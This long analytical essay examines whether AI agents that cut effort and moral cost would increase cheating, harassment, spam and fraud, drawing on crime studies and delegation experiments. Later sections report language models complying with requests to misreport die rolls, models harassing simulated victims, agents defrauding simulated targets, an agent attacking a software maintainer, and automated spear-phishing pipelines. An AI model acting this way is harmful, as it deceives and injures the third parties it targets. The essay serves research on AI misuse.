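Thieves who could no longer ride off on a motorcycle might have stolen something else. The researchers asked which other offences offer a similar mix of risk, effort and reward, and chose car and bicycle theft. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 between 1980 and 1986, much as they had over the seven years before the fines. Even if would-be motorcycle thieves committed all of these extra thefts, they would account for about 6% of the 100,000 missing motorcycle thefts. Bicycle thefts jumped in 1981 and 1982 but ended the period more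 than 50,000 below their 1980 level. That figure is less reliable, because household insurance stopped covering bicycles around 1983, which may have given owners less reason to report a theft. The researchers did not check whether thieves turned to robbing people for taxi fare, which they considered too different an offence to be a likely substitute.

Steering locks in Britain were less effective at first. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, new cars had to have them from about 1970, and the share of stolen cars that were new fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. The overall rate of car theft barely changed, because thieves turned to older cars without locks. An old car gets a thief home nearly as well as a new one, whereas a bicycle is a poor replacement for a motorcycle. Over a longer period the locks seem to have reduced theft for temporary use, perhaps because unprotected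 cars became rarer. Farrell and Brown (2015) also point to mounting evidence that better doors, windows and security lighting caused the later decline in household burglary in England and Wales.

Whether extra effort prevents an offence or just moves it therefore depends on how close the nearest substitute is. Online, there are usually many close substitutes. Someone blocked from one forum can open another in seconds, so making an offence harder in one place would probably achieve less than the helmets did.

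### Anonymous callers

Under the helmet law, a thief had to either plan ahead and bring a helmet or ride off without one and accept a higher risk that the police would stop him. The law therefore raised risk as well as effort, and separating their effects requires an offence that stayed just as easy to commit while the chance of getting caught went up.

Obscene telephone calls in New Jersey came close to that at the end of the 1980s. *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers* (Clarke, 1990) reports that such callers had run little risk. A victim of repeated calls could ask the telephone company for a "trap", a device that recorded every number that called the line, but traps were expensive and cumbersome. In October 1967, customers of the American Bell system reported 52,334 abusive calls, and only 78 led to convictions, or about one in 670.

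New Jersey Bell then introduced two services, Caller-ID and Call Trace. Caller-ID showed the incoming number on a display that cost about $70, plus $6.50 a month. Call Trace let any customer in the same areas pay $1 to have the last caller's number stored for the authorities. Dialling took as much effort as before, but callers could no longer count on staying anonymous.

Clarke compared 57 telephone exchange areas that had both services with 155 that had neither, using the months from June to September in 1988 and 1989. In the areas with the services, the company set about 70% fewer traps. It also opened around 300 cases a month based on Call Trace, up from about 10. The combined number of traps and trace cases fell by roughly 25% from a year earlier, compared with about 4% in the rest of the state. Six of the 57 areas already had the technology in 1988, so the comparison slightly understates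 any effect.

But Clarke counted the company's responses to complaints, not the calls themselves, and the new services changed how people dealt with calls. Police usually wanted three to five successful traces before opening a case. Staff may have advised victims to buy Caller-ID instead of asking for a trap, and a customer with a display could read the number back to the caller and threaten to report it. In October 1989 alone, customers used Call Trace 23,728 times. Only about 15% of the complaints that led to traps were about obscene calls. The rest were mostly about threats, other harassment, and hang-up calls. Clarke accepted that he had not shown a fall in calls, and thought that only a survey of customers could do so.

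In an earlier trial in Hudson County, traps fell by a third within six months, although fewer than 1% of customers had subscribed to Caller-ID. If callers were holding back, they were responding to a risk that was still very small. Clarke compared this with the introduction of the breathalyser in Britain, after which drunk driving fell sharply, then rose again as drivers realised how rarely the police caught anyone. The 1989 result suggests that novelty was not the whole explanation, but it covers too short a period to show that the effect lasted.

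During the trial, demand for traps rose by more than 50% in the rest of New Jersey, possibly because callers were choosing victims there instead. By 1989, when the services were available to about half of the company's customers, Clarke found no such rise. In Britain, callers could also withhold their number by dialling 141 first, according to an article from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies. BT, the telephone company, replied that it could still trace such calls for the police, and that some 2,500 malicious callers had been prosecuted or formally cautioned since July 1992.

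The helmet study gives convincing evidence that the offence fell, but it cannot separate the effect of effort from that of risk. Risk is isolated in the New Jersey study, which cannot show that the offence fell. We can't conclude from the 60% and 25% figures that effort matters more than twice as much as risk, because the offences differed and so did how much harder or riskier they became.

The telephone is also evidence against relying too heavily on effort as an explanation. Before Caller-ID, an obscene call took a few seconds and carried almost no risk. About 15% of households polled by New Jersey Bell had received at least one in the previous year, and a fairly small number of persistent callers could have made them all. Conscience or lack of interest must have kept most other people from making such calls, so an agent that could dial by itself would give few additional people a reason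 to start.

Traceability also had drawbacks for people who meant no harm. Critics of Caller-ID pointed out that it could expose women calling from refuges and discourage people from ringing helplines. In November 1989, Pennsylvania's regulator decided to let callers at particular risk block the display of their numbers.

### Spam and the filters that contained it

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn how few customers a spam business can survive on, so they infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of privately owned computers that criminals had infected and were using to send mail. Their paper, *Spamalytics*, is the source for the spam campaign that Herley compared with targeted attacks.

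Storm's controllers sent their orders through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. They edited the orders passing through so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. One campaign sold drugs from an online pharmacy. Others invited people to download "postcard" software that would have added their computers to the botnet. Storm would have sent the spam anyway, so the study didn't add to it.

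| Stage, March and April 2008 | Pharmacy campaign | Postcard campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits to the site, excluding automated ones | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Purchases attempted, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy got one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million addresses. Advertising by post cost at least $250 per thousand letters at the time, so at that response rate each sale would have cost about $3.1 million in mailings, and no one would have tried it. By email, the 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the whole pharmacy operation's revenue at around $7,000 a day.

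These figures are rough because the checkout page returned an error, so the researchers had to assume that people who reached it would have paid. They also warned strongly against applying rates from a few campaigns on one botnet to spam in general. The business was not wildly profitable either. Commercial spammers charged a little under $80 per million messages, so hiring one for this campaign would have cost more than $25,000. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, with programmers' wages as their main expense.

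Once email was cheap to send, spam could grow without many new offenders. One group with the right software could reach hundreds of millions of people, and an estimate from the time put total spam at more than 120 billion messages a day. Cheap sending also let spammers do harm far out of proportion to their gain. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. The real ratio was presumably higher, because the harm estimate covers only the United States.

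Email nevertheless remained usable, because filters removed most spam before anyone saw it. A mail server could refuse any message from an address on a shared blacklist of known spam sources. If the server accepted the message, software examined the contents and moved suspicious mail to a junk folder.

Kanich and colleagues observed both stages. About 81% of the infected computers that reported back appeared on one widely used blacklist, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Half of those added later were listed within an hour and a half. Of the computers that never appeared, more than three-quarters never reported delivering anything, so there was no reason to list them. The researchers also had Storm send mail to their own test accounts. Roughly one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached Hotmail.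 Their university department's filter, set slightly more leniently than usual, let through one in 760.

Filters put back some of the effort that email had removed. Blacklists pushed spammers into using infected home computers, and content filters forced them to vary the wording of each message automatically. Filters also pushed them to send even more, since so little got through. Society spent large sums on this substitute for postage, and Rao and Reiley say the damage would have been much higher without that investment. By 2013 spam was declining. *Why email spam is on the decline* (Mitchell, 2013) connected this with a change in the economics of online advertising that had filled the edge of Facebook pages with cheap, dubious advertisements. Some of the business may just have moved from email to paid advertising.

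Spam filtering is the best precedent for hoping that other restraints will replace effort, but it relied on features that an agent's message may lack. Spam came from machines with a bad reputation, and each campaign reached so many people that filters had plenty of examples to learn from. An agent can send a single well-researched complaint from its operator's normal email account, which gives filters neither a bad reputation to detect nor many examples to learn from.

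### Calls that nobody has to dial

Automated telephone calls, like spam email, take almost no effort per person, because a computer can dial numbers all day and play a recording. But they are harder to filter. An email filter can read a message before the recipient does, while a telephone company has to decide whether to let a call through before anybody has spoken. Apart from the pattern of earlier calls, the main clue is the number the call appears to come from.

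Callers learned to fake the number on the recipient's display. According to a bill file from the Alaska State Legislature, anyone with a ten-dollar calling card could do this, and even disguise their voice. A U.S. Senate hearing on the practice, known as spoofing, covered fraudsters who posed as court officers and told people that they had missed jury duty and would be arrested unless they paid a fine by card during the call. Because people had learned to trust the display, the service that New Jersey Bell had sold as a protection now made the lie more convincing.

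If caller ID deterred people, it did so only while faking a number was difficult, so traceability can also depend on effort. A technology that makes false identities easier to create lowers the expected punishment for everyone who uses one. A law against spoofing, such as the one proposed in Alaska, is hard to enforce against a caller whom nobody can identify.

### Who trolls, and how often

Research on trolling, which means upsetting or provoking others online, comes somewhat closer to showing how many people would behave badly if it were easier, which thefts and complaints do not show. Writing a nasty comment takes little effort and many sites let people do it under an invented name, so anyone who would misbehave when it is that easy has already had the chance.

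Gammon's *Over a quarter of Americans have made malicious online comments* (2014) reports that 28% of American adults surveyed by the polling company YouGov admitted to malicious online activity directed at a stranger. Salon's *Over one-quarter of Americans own up to Internet troll behavior* (2014) gives the sample as 1,125 people. Among those who had ever posted anything, 23% said they had argued maliciously over an opinion, and 12% said a moderator had removed one of their comments. *Haters Gonna Hate, Trolls Gonna Troll* cites comparable figures of 33% for Malaysia and 11% for Hungary.

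Respondents will have interpreted "malicious" differently, since it can describe anything from a death threat to a sarcastic remark about football. Some who had done worse may have denied it. The bigger limitation is that the survey measured only whether people had ever done such a thing, so someone who lost their temper once, years ago, counts the same as someone who insults strangers every night.

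Pew Research Center's *The State of Online Harassment* (2021) found that roughly four in ten of the 10,093 American adults it surveyed had experienced harassment online. This doesn't show how many people harass others, because one persistent person can harass hundreds. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025), Lee, Neumann and colleagues ran three studies with 1,090 participants and found that the public consistently and substantially overestimated the number of offenders.

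A few accounts write a disproportionate share of the posts on online platforms. *The Constant in HATE* (2024) cites research on Reddit, a large discussion site, in which abusive accounts made up less than 4% of users but wrote 33% of all comments. That figure includes their harmless comments, so it shows that abusive users are unusually active, not that they write a third of the abuse. Automation doesn't appear to explain such activity. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news sites, checked the most active 1% of users for near-identical posts and found that the vast majority did not repeat themselves in this way, so most were apparently people.

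Toxic posting was less concentrated among a few users on Twitter. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that most users had low average toxicity, as scored by software, but that a significant fraction had posted at least some highly toxic tweets. It concluded that removing such tweets would affect more than a small fringe of users.

The surveys and the platform records can both be right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a site has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 each post 20 abusive comments a month and 27,000 each post one a year. Then 28% of users have trolled, but 1% of users write about 90% of the abuse, or 20,000 of the 22,250 abusive comments in an average month.

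Cheap agents could affect these two groups very differently. Effort doesn't stop the thousand regulars, but their time is limited. If agents tripled their output, the site would get another 40,000 abusive comments a month, and moderators could deal with much of that by banning a thousand people. The occasional offenders could increase their output far more. If agents led each of them to post one abusive comment a week, they would post about 117,000 a month, and banning them would remove more than a quarter of the site's users.

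Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, gives some idea of how much a few accounts can post when nobody has to type. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that ten accounts had produced 141,258 toxic, manipulative or malicious items there, 20.5% of the total. The most prolific had posted 22,447 of these, which made up 35% of its output, so it must have posted about 64,000 items in all. The site had opened only that January, and no person could have typed that many in the time. An analysis of one unusual site can't show how operators would behave elsewhere, but it suggests that agents can remove the limit on hours that has held back even the most dedicated trolls.

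### Ordinary people on a bad day

Dividing people into trolls and everybody else assumes that each person's inclination to troll is fairly stable. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, tested whether circumstances could turn ordinary people into trolls. They recruited 667 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $2 to take a quiz and then join a discussion.

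The quiz had 15 questions and a five-minute limit. Half of the participants got an easy version and scored 11.2 on average. The rest got a hard version, scored 1.9, and learned that they had done far worse than the supposed average of 8. On a mood questionnaire, they reported feeling angrier, more tense and more depressed. Everyone then read an article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders in the 2016 Democratic primaries, and had to leave at least one comment. The first three comments already on the page were abusive for some participants and civil for others.

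Two raters judged the 791 resulting posts without knowing which group each participant was in. They classed 35% of posts as trolling when the quiz was easy and the comments were civil. A hard quiz or abusive comments alone raised this to just under half, and both together raised it to 68%. A bad mood increased the odds of trolling by 89%, and abusive comments by 68%.

Even the lowest figure is high. About a third of what participants wrote was rated offensive or irrelevant when nothing had annoyed them. This is partly because the raters counted irrelevant posts as well as offensive ones, and partly because participants had random usernames and were required to comment. Most people who read an article on a real site never comment, so the requirement makes the experiment less realistic as a study of websites. But it also makes the experiment more relevant to agents, because it shows what people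 write when they don't have to decide whether commenting is worth the effort.

Cheng and colleagues also examined 16.5 million posts from CNN.com, written between December 2012 and August 2013. Readers had flagged 3.5% of them as breaking the rules, and 26% of the flagged posts came from users with no earlier flags. The researchers take this as a sign that ordinary users do much of the trolling, but the evidence is limited because every habitual troll also has a first flagged post. Their statistical model is more persuasive, because it predicted trolling better from the state of the discussion and a user's most recent posts than from the user's longer history. *Will You Become the Next Troll?* concludes that trolling can be both self-driven and socially induced.

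After a user's post was flagged, their next post in a different discussion was most likely to be flagged if it came within five minutes, and the likelihood gradually fell as more time passed. This pattern is consistent with delay letting people calm down, though the researchers acknowledge that people with better self-control may simply wait longer.

If passing moods cause much of the abuse, counting ill-disposed people would do little to predict what agents would do. Almost anyone could want to abuse someone for ten minutes, which is long enough to instruct an agent to do it. The three abusive comments in the experiment were enough to make strangers more abusive, and participants did not need to know who had written them. A few operators whose agents fill a discussion with insults could therefore also make people who have never used an agent more abusive.

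## Experiments on how people behave when a machine acts for them

An AI agent reduces the effort of a bad act. It may also reduce the moral cost, because the person who wants the act done no longer has to do it themselves. That would matter most in the strict version of the invented city, where guilt and fear of punishment accounted for much of the restraint. Agents that saved only effort led to 7,600 letters there. If delegating the letter also lowered the moral cost by 15 euros, there would be 13,600.

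Psychologists and economists can study moral cost separately from effort by using tasks in which lying is as easy as telling the truth.

### Rolling dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments, many of which used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

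In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who or what reported | What the participant did | Fully honest (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | Chose the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | 75% |
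| Program with example data | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | 50% |
| Program with a general goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did cheated at almost the same rates as in the first. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when they could be vague. The chance to be vague doesn't seem to have attracted would-be cheats, though people who had it used it.

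Reporting a six takes no more effort than reporting a three, and nobody punished false reports in any of the groups. In the decision model, honesty therefore most likely fell because people felt less moral discomfort about lying. The researchers' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule turning ones into sixes has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the money and lets the machine work out how. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the study, Zoe Rahwan compares this to sending a drone into a shop with the instruction to get an item, which feels different from shoplifting in person.

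The 15% figure makes cheating with the dial look somewhat worse than it was, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead. The drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules is harder to explain, and the researchers had not predicted it. Vagueness can't be the cause, since anyone writing a rule to cheat has to state the lie exactly. Some people may be more willing to lie simply because a machine tells the lie for them.

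### Calling it cheating

A dial marked "maximize profit" doesn't show what the program will report, and its label makes lying sound respectable. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of these two features separately. All 788 participants used a dial like the one in the earlier study. Half could preview the reports that each setting would produce. Independently of that, half saw the ends of the dial labelled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of accuracy and profit.

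The preview made no significant difference to how much people cheated, though they did use it. Those who had it tried seven or eight settings on average, compared with about three in the group without it, and predicted their earnings more accurately. Labelling the dial with the word "cheating" had a large effect, raising the share who chose complete honesty from 11% to 30% and lowering the share who chose the most dishonest setting from 31% to 20%.

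Participants who could see the false reports in advance asked for them as readily as those who could not, so a respectable description of the act seems to matter more than uncertainty about what the machine will do. Even with the blunt labels, 70% asked for some exaggeration, compared with about 5% of those who reported in person in the first Köbis experiment. The two studies recruited different people, so the comparison is rough, but it again suggests that acting through a machine has some effect of its own.

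Neither study shows that participants felt less guilt. Those in the labelling experiment reported little guilt under any label, which could mean that they had found a good excuse or that they didn't care about 25 pence. Köbis and colleagues also asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern. The idea that participants felt less moral discomfort is inferred from what they did.

Operators of AI agents can choose how explicit to make their instructions. The person whose agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer told it "you respond, dont ask me", an instruction that does not mention doing anything wrong.

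### Machines that do as they are told

AI agents usually take instructions in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human.

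Another experiment used a tax instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income for a 35% tax that would go to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 people in the analysis wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. The difference is statistically significant but small, so people wanted only slightly more dishonesty from a machine than from a person.

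But the machines complied much more often than human agents did. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, yet fully carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for maximum cheating. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Compliance in the tax task was around 60%.

About 14% of the instructions written for machines in the die task asked for maximum cheating. If 1,000 people delegated the task, that would mean about 140 such requests. Human agents would carry out at most 56 of them, and a model with 98% compliance would carry out 137. Replacing human agents with the model would therefore more than double the number of these requests carried out, even if people asked for the same things, because human agents refuse more often.

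The researchers also added warnings to the models' instructions. The most effective warning, that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", worked best at the end of the user's message, where a dishonest operator would be unlikely to put it. Every warning reduced cheating by GPT-4, the oldest model, while the other three mostly kept cheating unless they got the strict warning in that position. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current models would respond. But operators can also choose which agent to use. In a supplementary study, participants who chose agents by their past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

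Afterwards, 74% of the participants in both tasks, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such a job themselves next time. An excuse to cheat was evidently not much of an attraction by itself. People are more likely to start using an agent to save time, and discover later that it is also easier to ask an agent to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves.

### Excuses that people already made with human delegates

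The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people with ordinary moral standards do harm without feeling like wrongdoers. He listed eight, including spreading responsibility across a group, shifting it to an authority and thinking of the victim as less than human. People can also shift responsibility to an obedient machine that works out the details.

People use human delegates in the same way. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews experiments by Bartling and Fischbacher and others in which delegation made people more selfish and led onlookers to punish them less. Delegating can therefore reduce the punishment people expect as well as their moral discomfort. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and Suchon, 2022) summarises an experiment by Hamman,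 Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose someone to make a donation for them tended to pick whoever would give least. In another experiment, people were far more willing to bribe an official through an intermediary than directly.

Hüholt and Szech tested whether people delegate more readily to an AI than to another person. They gave 5,639 people a choice between two donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate the decision. In the larger of the two studies, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was another participant. When the donation was real, the figures were 29.7% and 15.9%. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, and the difference was greater when the delegate was an AI.

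Neither donation was wrong, and participants could not gain from either, so this experiment is about avoiding a hard decision rather than escaping blame for wrongdoing. It also can't show that delegating made people feel less responsible, since people who felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. When asked for their reasons in the first study, 44% of those who chose an AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who chose a human, the figures were 4% and 44%. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some of the faith in AI was an excuse. In their second study, participants who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate to a human showed no such difference.

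*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the stranger significantly less. Generous people, who would normally feel worse about keeping the money, were more likely than selfish ones to use the AI. The participants who used it accepted extra tedium in order to feel less bad about keeping the money. If an agent also removed the tedium, people would not have to make that trade.

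Responsibility can also be diluted before anyone gives an instruction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), participants made choices that would train an algorithm. They chose more selfishly when other people's choices also went into the training data, which reduced each person's influence on the algorithm.

### An agent that feels like oneself

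All these explanations assume that delegation puts some distance between a person and an act. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft paper, argues that a highly personalised agent could have the opposite effect. If the agent has learned to make the choices its user would have made, its acts may feel like the user's own.

The draft's example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Under pressure for higher returns, the agent starts exploiting less-informed traders in thinly traded securities. The investor can see the trades, but they look like her usual strategy working well, so she never asks whether they are wrong.

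In Bandura's account, people are at least partly aware of a moral problem and then explain it away. They would feel little guilt because they blame the machine, and would regain some restraint if somebody took away that excuse. In the Proxy Agency account, users would feel fully responsible for what the agent does, but would still feel little guilt because they would not notice anything wrong until the harm became obvious. They would therefore step in later with an agent trained on their own habits than with a generic one. According to the draft, this effect should be strongest when the agent proposes or drafts an action and the user can still choose or veto it. If so, a button for approving each step would be less of a safeguard than it looks.

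Participants felt less responsible after delegating to an AI, which fits Bandura's account better than the draft's. But the preview did not reduce cheating, which fits the draft's claim that seeing what a machine does isn't enough if people don't classify it as wrong. None of these experiments used an agent trained on the participant's own behaviour, so they can't show which account is right, and the draft's predictions remain untested.

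The two accounts may also apply to different operators. According to the draft, operators would still notice vivid or explicit harm, and somebody who orders an agent to torment a former partner already knows what the harm is. If the agent's messages felt like the operator's own, the operator should still feel guilty. The draft's argument is more worrying for well-meaning operators of agents such as Muse, which can read their email and learn how they normally deal with people.

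### When delegation makes people more cooperative

Delegating can improve how people behave. Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a game in which group members must each give up some money to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and avoided the loss more often when artificial agents played for them. The researchers suggest that choosing an agent in advance worked as a commitment, because players could no longer withhold money at the last moment or retaliate when they felt let down. An agent could likewise restrain an angry operator by keeping to a plan the operator made when calmer.

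RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports the first results of a project by Terrucha and Köbis that is designed to involve 3,200 participants. Delegating to AI made people more generous when dividing money with someone else, but less cooperative in three other games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The increase in generosity conflicts with Tontrup and Sprigman's result, perhaps partly because their participants chose whether to involve an AI in a transfer, while the newer project also required some people to delegate. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money.

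Negotiation is closer to what people ask of personal agents. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three, with an AI that could advise them, coach them or act for them. The AI's proposals created more total gain for the group than people's own did. When the AI only advised or coached, participants often changed or ignored its suggestions and lost much of that benefit. The experiment did not test misconduct, but the same tendency to change or ignore suggestions could protect a third party whom a suggestion would harm.

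Delegation can also affect how the other side behaves. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a lending game in which borrowers were less likely to repay if the lender had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm. They attributed this to the lender's apparent lack of effort and involvement. Lenders were still more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite research in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine than with a human. A council that uses AI to answer AI-written objections might therefore receive a larger number of dishonest objections.

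Delegating to machines could change how a population behaves even if it never weakened anyone's conscience. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's moral preferences stay fixed during each interaction, and AI changes only which actions are possible and how much people gain from them. Some kinds of people then do better than others, so the mix in the population shifts over time. An experiment that observes volunteers in a single session would not detect this shift.

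### From small lies to cruelty

Participants in the die task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. A larger sum might tempt some people who stayed honest in the task, while the risk of prison that could come with it might deter some who lied. The task does predict some dishonest conduct outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, but none of these involves wanting another person to suffer.

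Delegation may affect cruelty differently from dishonesty. An operator can prompt an agent to lie by telling it to "maximize profit", without mentioning lying, but an instruction to harass somebody has to identify the victim, which leaves less room to be vague. Some of the satisfaction may also come from writing the insult personally, in which case using an agent would make the act less satisfying as well as easier. Operators have a better excuse when they delegate a complaint, since "make sure the council takes this seriously" sounds reasonable even if it leads to 200 letters.

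Most of the participants were online volunteers who gave one set of instructions and finished within a single session. In the first two Köbis experiments their delegate was a simple program, and in the later ones it was a language model that only had to report numbers. An operator whose agent works for weeks gets replies from the people it contacts and can see how it has affected them. Operators might then feel the guilt that a vague instruction had helped them avoid, or they could stop reading the replies.

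## Tests of which costs an agent removes for an ill-disposed operator

An operator who leaves the replies for an agent to read avoids one of the more unpleasant parts of a campaign. Someone who harasses or spams people also has to research the targets, write the messages, respond to answers, keep going for weeks and perhaps pose as several people. Researchers have tested language models on most of these tasks. Much of the evidence comes from phishing, because an employer can send staff a harmless imitation and count who clicks, whereas it would be unethical to harass volunteers for weeks to see how they react.

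### Finding out about a target

The largest trial started with only the email addresses of 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, wrote a program that searched the web for each address and had a language model condense the first five results into a short profile. The program found information about 4,010 people, or 52%, so the rest could only get generic messages.

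A program does better if it starts with more information. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) gave their program each participant's affiliation and field of work. It produced an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile in 88% of cases, found the right person but little of use in 8%, and described somebody else in 4%. When two of the researchers compiled four profiles by hand, each profile took more than 23 minutes.

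The 4% matters more for harassment than for fraud. A fraudster loses a few cents on an email that mentions the wrong person's research. But at that rate, a harassment campaign against 1,000 people would include about 40 profiles of strangers, and some of the abuse might reach them instead.

Social media can supply more personal details. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) collected 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and found that a model extracted little new information about a person after the first 10 to 15 posts. The emails it then wrote usually contained only one or two true details about the recipient, and it made up most of the other names, places and organisations. That may be enough for a fake concert offer, but a harasser who wants to frighten someone with personal details would have to check them.

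Longer profiles did not make the Braunschweig emails more effective either. About 12% of people with short or medium profiles clicked, compared with 6% of those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues noticed that the model paraphrased more and wrote vaguer emails when it had more material.

### Writing the messages

All the Braunschweig employees knew that a phishing exercise was coming, but not exactly when. Over two weeks the researchers sent each of them one email with a link that opened a page of safety advice. A senior researcher wrote 100 of the personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

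| Type of email | Delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by hand | 99 | 24% |
| Personalised, written by a model | 3,177 | 10% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that automatic personalisation almost triples the click rate. This probably overstates its effect, because the personalised emails went only to people with public information about them, while the generic ones went mostly to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information. On average, about 7% of them clicked when a model had written the email and 5% when a person had. So among comparable people, personalisation raised the click rate to roughly 1.5 to 2 times that of generic emails.

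Heiding and colleagues got much higher rates from 101 volunteers, mostly at universities, who thought they had signed up for a study of targeted marketing emails. Ordinary spam got clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails from human experts and fully automated emails each got 54%, and automated emails that a person had checked got 56%.

In one trial the model matched a person, and in the other it did less than half as well. The Braunschweig comparison is fairer, since its human author wrote to each recipient individually and had the same kind of information as the model. The experts in the smaller trial wrote one text for all 24 people in their group. A formatting accident also changed the link in 11 of those emails, and 72% of the people who got the altered version clicked, compared with about 5 of the other 13. But Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models on their own hardware, and in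 a side test ChatGPT produced better profiles. The gap between model and person has probably narrowed since.

Phishing messages that take little effort to write can still fail. In Heiding and Lermen (2025), *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 108 older volunteers received up to three AI-written emails each, and 12 volunteers clicked. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey on phishing at work, points out that a message has to fit the recipient's job and avoid details that reveal it as phishing.

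Harassment depends less on deception. An insult does not have to fool anyone, and a complaint to a council only has to look real enough that somebody must read it. For harassment, the more relevant result from Braunschweig is that a program on one graphics card could research a named person and write to them in about 45 seconds.

### Answering back and keeping going

A campaign that reacts to its target is harder to automate than a single email. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested automated harassment of this kind by having one language model play a harasser and another play the victim for up to ten turns. A third model judged whether each message was abusive. In the basic version, the harasser had only a role and a goal. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, produced harassment in 64% of cases, usually in its first or second message.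 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 39% and took almost four turns on average.

The two models also behaved differently as conversations went on. In more elaborate versions of the test, about 41% of Llama's first messages contained insults, but only 13% of its fifth messages did. Gemini's share rose from 48% to 73%. Most of the abuse consisted of insults and general hostility, and much less of it was sexual or racial. Padhi and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated on preventing the kinds of abuse that would embarrass them most.

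Persistence also makes agents more successful at fraud, at least against simulated victims. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that agents running on DeepSeek-R1 got money in 11% of private conversations by the fifth round and in 60% by the fortieth. With Claude Sonnet 4, the figure rose from 10% to 77%. A human fraudster would need hours to write forty patient replies to a suspicious stranger.

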